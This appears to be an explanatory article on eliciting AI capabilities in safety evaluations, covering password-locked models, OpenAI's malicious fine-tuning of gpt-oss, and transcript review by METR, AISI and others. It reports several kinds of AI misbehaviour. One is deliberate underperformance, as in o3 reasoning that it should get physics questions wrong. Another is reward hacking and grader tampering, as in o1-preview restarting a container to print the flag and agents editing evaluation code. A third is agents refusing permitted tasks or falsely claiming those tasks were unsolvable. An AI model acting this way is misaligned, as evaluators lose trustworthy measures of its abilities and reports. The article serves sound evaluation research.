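Whenever a new harness raised an unchanged model's score, the model's earlier failures turned out to have been weak evidence of inability. Evaluators can get stronger evidence by training the model on the task before testing it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to improve its answers, so it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right prompt. A model that still fails after good training is much more likely to lack the ability.

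The argument assumes that training can bring out an existing ability with little data. Teaching a model something new usually takes far more. Researchers have checked this assumption on password-locked models.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Telling a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but putting a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. An ability is hidden from testers who don't know a prompt that works.

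Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models, using an idea from an earlier Redwood Research post, *Password-locked models*. Another aim of that post was to find out how well an organisation could hide its model's abilities.

The researchers took models of about seven billion parameters and trained each one to give its best answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the answers of a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried various elicitation methods without the password, using the score with the password as the ceiling for each method.

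They did this for four tasks: writing programs, solving math problems, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### How many examples it took

The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. GPT-4 generated the examples for the programming and mathematics tasks. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

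The trained models came close to the ceiling on programming, mathematics and MMLU. On code critiques a large gap remained, even though the researchers had good reference critiques to train on. When they trained instead on critiques written by the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, the gap almost disappeared. So the locked model had the ability, but the reference critiques were not good examples for bringing it out.

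Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the ceiling, and more examples of the same quality didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was worse at the tasks, Claude 3's score after training may have been too low.

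The examples didn't have to cover every subject. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. When a model had been locked on both programming and mathematics, examples of one could unlock the other, sometimes even when the two had different passwords. The effect was less consistent between subjects in MMLU. Examples from a domain the researchers hadn't locked were not very effective, so an evaluator can't assume that training on a harmless task will bring out a dangerous skill.

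All of these locks came from a short round of fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning might remove them unusually easily. To check, the researchers trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, with the lock in place from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it needed two to four times as much data.

### When nobody can supply good examples

Evaluators may be unable to demonstrate a task as well as the model could do it. If they can still recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is trained towards the successful ones.

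Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems without the password, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write programs and critique code, as did a related method that compares pairs of answers.

Both methods needed a starting model that sometimes succeeded. They worked much less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a one-billion-parameter model that could hardly do the problems. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

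If the locked model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 has about a 47% chance of containing at least one success, so training will soon have something to strengthen. If it succeeds once in a million, all 32,000 attempts over 50 rounds have only about a 3% chance of containing one. Even a 5% success rate is a problem for this procedure, because a round would yield about 32 correct answers and half of the 64 answers in the training set would be wrong. A model that had first trained on some mediocre examples often reached a high score in fewer steps.

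Reinforcement learning probably had an easier task in these experiments than it would in a real evaluation, because the weak models had learned from the strong models' answers, which left traces of the right approach for training to find. The researchers also failed to get PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to work properly. Because they knew the models had the ability, they could attribute the failure to the algorithm, but an evaluator who got the same result with a real model might conclude that the model lacked it.

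Their test models were also a poor check on prompting, because nobody had tried to make the locks resist clever prompts. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on password-locked models and on a second kind of test model designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder kind on code generation. Testing a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would therefore have overstated how well it worked.

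### Bounding people and bounding the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay from Redwood Research, distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation aims to bound what people could get out of a model by prompting it, building a harness for it or training it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation aims to bound what the model itself might do if something in real use brings out behaviour that the test did not.

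The same result can call for different readings depending on the concern. Suppose a model fails a task, then succeeds after training on a thousand examples. The success counts in full if the concern is an attacker who could collect those examples, whether training uncovered the skill or taught it. But it may overstate the danger if the concern is how the released model might behave without more training. The essay's extreme example is that one could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever its prompt contains the date 2024, which would not show what it could do before that training.

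An evaluator can reduce this problem by training the model on different tasks from the ones in the test, but the training may then fail to remove a weakness that appears only on the test. The essay imagines ten dangerous tasks divided at random, five for training and five for testing. The model does badly on a test task that requires colluding with another AI system. Because none of the training tasks involved collusion, the evaluator can't be sure that training removed whatever was holding the model back. A random split is reassuring only when there are enough tasks for each kind to appear in both sets.

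A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case the evaluator needs evidence that the training would have removed that behaviour too.

### When a failure after training gives a bound

A model's failure after training is strong evidence of its limits only if the training rewarded better performance and worked. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes several ways either condition can fail.

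Fine-tuning can fail to elicit an ability when there are too few good examples. Redwood's password-locked models often needed only one, but they had been specially trained to perform the skill they were hiding. A natural ability may take more examples to elicit. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and if an evaluator can afford only a handful, the model may fail at a task it could have done after training on more.

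The model's best method can also be better than the one in the training examples. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts would check less often and might do worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model find its own method, but only if it happens to find a good one and the grader recognises it. If human graders can't tell excellent work from adequate work, the training won't reward excellent work more.

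If a model never reaches the reward, evaluators can suggest an approach and check whether the model follows it competently. Where the model's actions are suspiciously poor, they can also write better ones by hand and train the model on those. This help depends on someone knowing an approach worth suggesting. A task such as hiding messages in ordinary text has an enormous number of possible methods, and nobody may know which one suits the model.

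Training can also fail to settle on a good solution. The essay gives the example of a future model that can learn continuously over a month of work because it has generalised from learning over days. Training it directly on month-long tasks might fail for technical reasons, even though the model could do them. PPO failed on the locked models in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

Finally, training may leave a small amount of underperformance, because rare mistakes hardly affect the average score. That is tolerable if the risk depends on average performance, but less so if a single success on any of many tasks would be dangerous. The essay suggests allowing for this underperformance with a safety margin, as METR had proposed in 2024.

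Trying the planned training on a password-locked model first can reveal many of these problems. But researchers can only lock an ability they have already observed, so the test can't show whether the same training would bring out one that nobody has seen.

### Removing refusals

The simplest use of fine-tuning in safety tests is to make a helpful-only model, one trained not to refuse requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The version prepared for release scored 0% because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

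OpenAI used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model's scores held up on general tests, such as a set of hard science questions. These general tests are necessary because training that damaged the model would replace refusals with another cause of low scores.

A developer can use the same helpful-only model for many tests. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that this works because reluctance to cause harm tends to show up across many tasks, so training against it on some dangerous tasks will probably remove it from others. But a narrower habit may survive this training. For instance, a model asked to fool a detector that reads its internal state might write what a person would say, instead of working out what would fool the detector. When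 a developer can't rule out such habits on a task, the essay recommends training the model on that task.

In cybersecurity, removing refusals may make no difference. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b never refused their hacking tasks even before the extra training. OpenAI's o3 refused 0.7% of the time, so they used its ordinary version for comparison.

Outside testers generally depend on the developer for a helpful-only version of a closed model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an example from 2026. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, covers both a launch candidate and a "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model whose external safeguards are also switched off.

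### OpenAI plays the attacker

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals and also train it to be better at harmful tasks. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It called this process malicious fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the means to collect specialised data and at least $1 million for computation, but who lacked the resources to build such a model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning system OpenAI used for its reasoning models. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there and that modest extra training would not change that.

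For biology, they taught gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, which had raised scores on similar tests before, and trained it on public and internal biology questions. Early experiments showed that it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a Linux machine, security tools and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions. They used Cybench, the set of 40 harder challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

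They then compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its High threshold for dangerous capability in both fields. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They also compared the biology results with three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Large gains in biology, almost none in hacking

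The training substantially improved gpt-oss on many biology tests. On OpenAI's own tests, the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. In four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even though the training specifically targeted that skill.

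The trained model's score on professional cybersecurity challenges rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained model three percentage points behind o3. Neither model completed any of five longer exercises on simulated networks without help.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to what the training changed. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and from web search. In cybersecurity, there were no refusals to remove, and the trained model did not attempt a search in 74% of cases. Searching produced something useful only 4% of the time.

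They also tried other ways to raise the hacking score. Training on successful attempts by a stronger model didn't help, and neither did rewording those attempts in gpt-oss's own style. Letting the model propose several actions at each step and choose the best helped a little. None of these methods added more than four points. Repeated attempts did raise the score, and the researchers estimated that 367 attempts per challenge would bring it to 75%. They thought needing that many attempts would probably deter only attackers working on live systems. An attacker who can spend a million dollars on training may not find 367 attempts a serious obstacle.

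The cybersecurity result is a weaker bound than the amount of training suggests, because most of the remaining failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands could run, made errors in calling tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed when it should have kept working. METR's guidelines classify an unchecked guess with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure. The training should have discouraged these habits, because they made the model lose reward, but they persisted. They may be hard to remove from this model, or training on 264 challenges may have been too little.

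Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was simple and that designs with several cooperating agents had done better in other studies. Their training data also included no previously unknown flaws in real software. In its model card, OpenAI says the biology tests were designed to find the upper limit of what gpt-oss could do, but that the hacking test scores are probably lower bounds.

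### What the outside reviewers could check

Before releasing the model, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on the method. METR (2025) submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. They had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days, so METR could not recommend a much longer elicitation effort. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

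Some of the advice changed the study. OpenAI added the training on faulty protocols after a recommendation to use data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of debugging laboratory protocols. It also reran the models on that test after finding that an earlier version had overstated their performance. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from all reviewers. It rejected a recommendation to have the model generate several candidates and pick the best in every test. It had tried this in some of the cybersecurity tests and expected little further gain.

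OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted. METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considers the sixth, a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them with METR.

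The missing thresholds matter because so much depended on one test. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also fell short of the expert level on ProtocolQA. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how much more elicitation was needed to change OpenAI's conclusion, or whether a score near the expert level would have changed it.

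METR also notes that OpenAI's study didn't cover one route open to attackers. A biology company with more money than the study's assumed attacker could retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the new weights, which someone with few resources could then use.

### Comparing models that were trained differently

OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological risk from models that anyone could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model on OpenAI's biology tests, but on most of them at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss.

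OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models, and in its own tests they ran without a browser. This unfair comparison strengthens OpenAI's argument wherever another model did as well as gpt-oss, because that model would probably have done better with equal effort. It also makes any claim about how far ahead gpt-oss was less reliable. On one new test of fixing laboratory mistakes, both versions of gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, but nobody knows how much of that lead would remain if OpenAI had fine-tuned the rivals too.

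A comparison with existing models also can't show that any of them is safe. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology when it released gpt-oss, and the researchers expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before the release of an open model. It also recommends that developers consider other changes an outsider could make, such as merging the model with another, removing parts of it or editing what it has learned, none of which OpenAI's study tried.

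Further training can also make existing test results out of date, even when nobody means any harm. In June 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* described a model for biology and drug discovery that the company made by further training GPT-5.5. OpenAI limited access to vetted organisations. It relied on GPT-5.5's test results outside biology, where it considered the two models comparable, but a low biology score for GPT-5.5 would not show an upper limit on what the new model could do in biology.

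Despite this work, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established evaluation methods can't provide high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks, and it lists more reliable elicitation among the open research problems.

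## 2024 to 2026: reading agent transcripts becomes part of the evaluation

Wallace and colleagues examined how gpt-oss's runs went wrong and found that most of its remaining failures had little to do with hacking. METR had made this kind of review part of its evaluations in 2024. That year it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and classed just over half of the failures it reviewed as spurious, or easily fixed. The tasks came from 30 families covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models later that year, so many failures looked fixable that it would not put an upper bound on the models' capabilities.

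### Six days with o1-preview

OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason at length before they answer. According to the September system card for o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of the model on 26 August, the smaller o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September. METR's testing ended on 9 September, so it had six days with o1-preview.

In METR's basic harness, o1-preview scored lower than existing public models. Both o1 models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but they seemed better than public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted the harness so that the o1 models advised other models. The resulting agents did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in the basic harness. The changes made for o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models,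 which suggests that the basic harness was a particularly bad fit for it.

METR did not state an upper bound because the models' reasoning and planning looked strong, a little work on the harness had raised the scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations. METR expected more computation or a small amount of fine-tuning to improve the results.

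Online discussions of these tests often quote a figure of 70%, which comes from a later evaluation reported in the December system card for the full o1 model (OpenAI, 2024). METR estimated that around 70% of all observed failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly, even after it had tailored the harness. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, so the figure describes neither o1-preview nor the o1 that OpenAI released. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, presumed that METR had tested the final model.

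In the simple harness, this checkpoint also did worse than a public model. When METR let it choose among six options at each step, it performed about as well as humans given two hours per task. It also beat the score Claude 3.5 Sonnet got in the simple harness, although Claude was not given the improved one. METR did not know what format OpenAI had trained o1 to use for tool calls, which may explain some of the tool errors.

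Correcting the spurious failures, 70% of the total, would not necessarily turn them all into successes. When METR corrected an obvious mistake in ten of GPT-4o's failed runs, four succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious. If four in ten of those succeeded once corrected, the agent would reach about 57 successes. If all of them did, it would reach 82. METR's ten runs came from a different model, so 57 is only an illustration. The range from 40 to 82 is wide enough to explain why METR would not name a limit.

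OpenAI's own hacking tests also suggest caution was sensible. In the September system card, the final o1-preview solved 43.0% of high-school capture-the-flag tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 7.3% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each task. In December, the figures for o1-preview were 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributes the difference to an updated evaluation method and calls it slight, but the professional score more than doubled.

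The new o1 solved only 46%, 13% and 13%. OpenAI said it scored below its predecessor, o1-preview, largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. Under METR's guidelines, a new model being worse at this basic skill is a sign of inadequate elicitation. thezvi thought o1 did too poorly on many of OpenAI's safety tests for the results to be taken seriously as measures of its ability.

### Tool errors, refusals and broken harnesses

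METR's reviews covered a few models in its own harnesses. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The researchers reviewed the transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, which uses language models to search them.

One of these, AssistantBench, asks agents to find information on the web and tells them not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the information they needed but didn't answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient. The grader counted this as a failure. A user might well prefer this caution, but the score understates how well the model can search.

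The team also found faults unrelated to the models' behaviour. OpenAI changed its interface so that o3 and o4-mini no longer accepted one setting, which broke several harnesses. GPT-5's reasoning did not work at first in the software that connected the harnesses to different companies' models. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a harness can fail silently and the score table will then show an ordinary failure. Some providers replaced the model behind an existing name without notice, so two runs with the same label might test different weights.

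Reading the logs also exposed a fault that could make agents look more capable than they were. A harness for the airline version of τ-Bench, a customer service test, had leaked data to the agent. An automated review found the leak only after the team had spent a significant amount on the runs, and the team discarded that harness's results.

Turning up the models' reasoning effort, which an evaluator might expect to help, reduced accuracy in the majority of runs.

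In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of transcripts from its own safety tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that AISI had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because of refusals. Some were hard refusals, in which the model abruptly ended the test, and others were soft refusals, in which it stopped engaging with the task without saying so. The grader counted both as failed hacking attempts, so anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. The size of this effect depends on the model; gpt-oss, for example, never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks.

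Kirgis and colleagues also cite Kapoor's work and a study of SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, for the claim that tool-use errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. That figure calls for the same caution as METR's 70%, because a model may make a tool error, recover from it and then fail for another reason.

### What a score can hide

By May 2026, many evaluators had described such problems, but their findings were scattered across blog posts, papers and social media. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and compared the problems they found with reports from METR, AISI and other safety organisations. They grouped the problems by what people usually infer from a score: that the model has an ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the model is safe to deploy.

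| Inference | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects the model's ability | The score is too high because the agent finds the answer or interferes with the grader | Agents found the flags for Cybench hacking tasks in online write-ups |
| The score reflects the model's ability | The score is too low because of missing tools, strict grading, refusals or deliberate underperformance | Installing missing Python packages raised performance on a hacking test by 10% |
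| The ability will be useful in practice | The test's limits or standards differ from those in real use | Project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass |
| The agent is safe to deploy | Harmful actions do not show in the score | Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount |

Deliberate underperformance is particularly hard to detect from a score. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should intentionally get them wrong. Without the transcript, its wrong answers would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

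Strict grading can lower a score even when the agent's work is correct. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of agent tasks, underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On CORE-Bench, graders accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. Kirgis and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the score.

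Anthropic did not break down Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%. If the CORE-Bench figure is in percentage points, strict grading would account for 17 of the 53 points, and the other repairs and the less restrictive harness would account for the rest.

### What "under-elicited by nearly 50%" measures

Kirgis and colleagues then reviewed the airline version of τ-Bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. They examined results for 13 models in a simple tool-calling harness and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors. In one task, for example, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

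The researchers report that performance was "under-elicited by nearly 50%". They measured performance as pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five of five attempts, averaged over the tasks. For a task with n runs and c successes, their estimate is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

which is the number of ways to choose five successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any five. Averaged over the 13 models, the score was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 without known faults. The first figure is 48% lower than the second.

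But nobody repaired the faulty tasks or reran the agents. The agents had almost no reliable successes on the faulty tasks, so dropping them halved the number of tasks and left the number of successes about the same. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 successes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10.

The 40.0% is a fairer estimate of how the agents do on sound tasks. They would score about the same on a repaired 50-task test if the repaired tasks were about as hard as the others, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. Their score would be 20% if they failed all 25 repaired tasks and 70% if they always succeeded on them. An elicitation gap is a difference in scores between two levels of effort on the same tasks, so the study found a measurement fault of uncertain size rather than an elicitation gap.

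Using pass^5 also makes some faults look larger. Suppose an agent would always succeed at a task, but one run in five fails because ambiguous instructions mislead the simulated customer. The agent's single-attempt success rate falls from 100% to 80%, while its pass^5 falls to 0.8^5, or about 33%. An airline might care about that difference in reliability, but someone asking whether the agent can do the task at all should look at the single-attempt rate.

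Kirgis and colleagues also used the transcripts to find out how easily simulated customers could talk an agent into breaking the rules. In 13 valid tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Better elicitation of correct answers would not reveal this weakness.

### How to review a set of transcripts

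Before Kirgis and colleagues published their case study, a group led by AISI researchers had set out a general procedure for log analysis. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) illustrates it with a test on Cybench's 40 hacking tasks. The group ran each task ten times, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The agents had a ReAct harness and a Linux machine with security tools, but their scores were unexpectedly low.

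The reviewer first decides what the review is for. Dubois and colleagues, for example, wanted to know whether anything had invalidated the results. To answer such a question, a reviewer needs to know what the agent saw, including its prompts, tools and error messages. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, researchers discovered only afterwards that error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which the model could have inferred that it was being tested.

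Evaluators then have to put the logs into a searchable database, leaving out empty or incomplete runs. Dubois and colleagues gathered 1,247 transcripts from four models. Removing incomplete runs makes comparison easier but can also hide harness crashes on long tasks, so evaluators should record how many runs they removed and why.

Someone then has to read a sample of the transcripts. A random sample shows what is typical, while a targeted one is more likely to uncover faults. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at passes, failures, runs that ended near a limit, and tasks with widely varying results. An agent that succeeds in suspiciously few steps may have taken a shortcut. If an agent solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, the easy tasks may be broken. In the low-scoring Cybench runs, the reviewers found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through.

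To find out how common this was, the reviewers first ran a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It missed clear refusals in other words. They replaced it with a language model that read whole transcripts and sorted them into four categories:

- **No refusal:** the agent earnestly tried to solve the task.
- **Partial refusal:** it showed some reluctance but made meaningful progress.
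- **Indirect refusal:** it avoided the task without openly refusing.
- **Critical refusal:** it refused persistently and never attempted the task.

The reviewing model needed clear instructions, because in early trials it sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise asking such a model to explain its reasoning before it gives a label and to cite the relevant lines, because reviewing models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

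People then check a sample of the labels. The sample should include every category, as well as runs the model did not flag, so that reviewers can find what it missed. Where a label requires judgement, several people should rate each transcript, ideally without knowing the model's answer or the result the researchers expect. The reviewers revise the category definitions based on the mistakes they find, then check the labels again.

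Finally, the evaluator can change the prompt, harness or task and rerun the affected cases, which is the only one of these steps that can measure a suspected elicitation gap. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning refused tasks or using a detected refusal to trigger more elicitation. They do not report a new Cybench score from such a rerun, so it is unclear how much refusals lowered the original score.

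### How reliable a model is as a reviewer

Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal detector achieved an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 when it only had to decide whether a refusal had occurred. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that are flagged. Across all four categories, 99.0% of the detector's labels were correct.

Those figures come from a favourable test. A researcher labelled the validation set directly, which Dubois and colleagues thought reasonable because refusals are relatively objective. Their description of the check is also inconsistent. They name GPT-5 as the model they validated but give scores for Sonnet 4, and they describe the set as both 400 samples and 25% of the dataset, although a quarter of 1,247 is about 312.

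In the τ-Bench review, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the harder task of deciding whether a failed run was the agent's fault or the test's. Kirgis and colleagues compared the models' judgements, and those from an earlier review by an Amazon team, with their own list of 25 faulty tasks.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | On the researchers' list | Not on the list | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
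| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The models rarely missed a faulty task, but they too often flagged sound ones as faulty. If the researchers had accepted GPT-5's verdicts unchecked, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks and kept only 15 of the 50. The researchers checked the tasks after the models had produced an initial list, which may have influenced their judgements, so the models' true accuracy could be lower.

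Having a second model check the first would not have solved this. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 29 tasks in common. Only 23 of the tasks GPT-5 flagged were on the researchers' list, so both models wrongly flagged at least six of the same tasks. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing several models mainly to find unclear cases, but that comparison won't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

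Models that review transcripts are thought to catch explicit signs, such as an agent openly planning to cheat, more reliably than subtle ones. They can also lose track of details in a long transcript, and nobody has established how quickly their reliability declines with length. Longer agent runs increase the need for automated review but may also make it less accurate.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even unreliable models can help judge other models, because finding one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Their results support using models to find candidate cases, but a precision of 0.66 is too low for a model to change a score without human review.

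### Successes that did not count

Reviewing transcripts can also lower a score. In one of OpenAI's hacking tasks, o1-preview was supposed to obtain a flag, a hidden string of text, by breaking into a program in a separate container, an isolated environment on the test machine. A bug had stopped the container from starting. While looking for the container, the model found that a configuration error had left the controls for all the containers accessible. It used these controls to start a new copy of the broken container with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI recognised this as reward hacking, which means reaching the measured goal in a way the designers did not intend.

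This success should not count as evidence that the model can find the planned flaw, but it may be more worrying than an ordinary success to an evaluator asking whether the model might do something dangerous. A single pass or fail can't record both results. In the same set of tests, most of the professional-level solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. For example, one model used a simple Python technique where the known solutions used an advanced one. That solution would be good enough for an attacker, so an evaluator has little reason to reject it.

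Other shortcuts give less evidence of skill. Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that found the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and coding agents that read the official fix in a project's later history. Some agents edited the evaluation code to report success. Better tests can block known shortcuts, but Kirgis and colleagues expect more capable agents to find new ones.

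A run can also pass without cheating but fall short of what a user needs. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a small set of real software tasks where an agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review.

For the strongest models, how evaluators score cheating can affect the result more than the harness does. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs.

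Every way of scoring a cheating run assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that it could have, or that the shortcut is as good as a solution. Leaving it out assumes the model would have done about as well as on the remaining tasks, which is too generous if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. The best fix is to close the loophole and run the task again, as with a spurious failure. An evaluator that can't do this should publish the score under each rule.

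### Correcting in one direction

An agent's score after transcript review depends on whether reviewers look for unfair failures, unfair successes, or both. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 runs, but ten of the failures should have been passes and ten of the passes involved cheating. Correcting only the failures raises the score to 40%, correcting only the passes lowers it to 20%, and correcting both leaves it at 30%. Each correction is justified, so a company could honestly report 40% to customers or 20% to a safety regulator.

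The τ-Bench review has this weakness. Kirgis and colleagues began by looking for tasks that agents almost always failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They told the reviewing models to stop as soon as they saw that a run had passed. The procedure could therefore find tasks that wrongly failed agents, but not runs that wrongly passed. Removing only tasks of the first kind was bound to raise the average. The faults look real, since the Amazon team had independently flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks, but it is unclear how much of the rise to 40.0% would remain after an equally thorough review of the successes.

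While checking their refusal detector, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up and claimed that a task was unsolvable or the test machine was broken, so they broadened their definition of indirect refusal to include these cases. Some of those agents may have been unwilling to spend effort on the task. Others may have been unable to solve it, and counting their failures as refusals would treat evidence of inability as a fault of the test. Rerunning the tasks with a stronger instruction to continue would help separate the two.

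METR's guidelines deliberately make spurious successes harder to remove than spurious failures. That is defensible in a safety test, where missing a dangerous ability is the worse mistake, but it produces a poor estimate for a buyer who wants to know how often the agent will work. Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding the purpose first, because it determines how much evidence a finding needs. One confirmed case may be enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, but the reviewer needs reliable counts of a fault in both passed and failed runs to show that it explains a model's low score.

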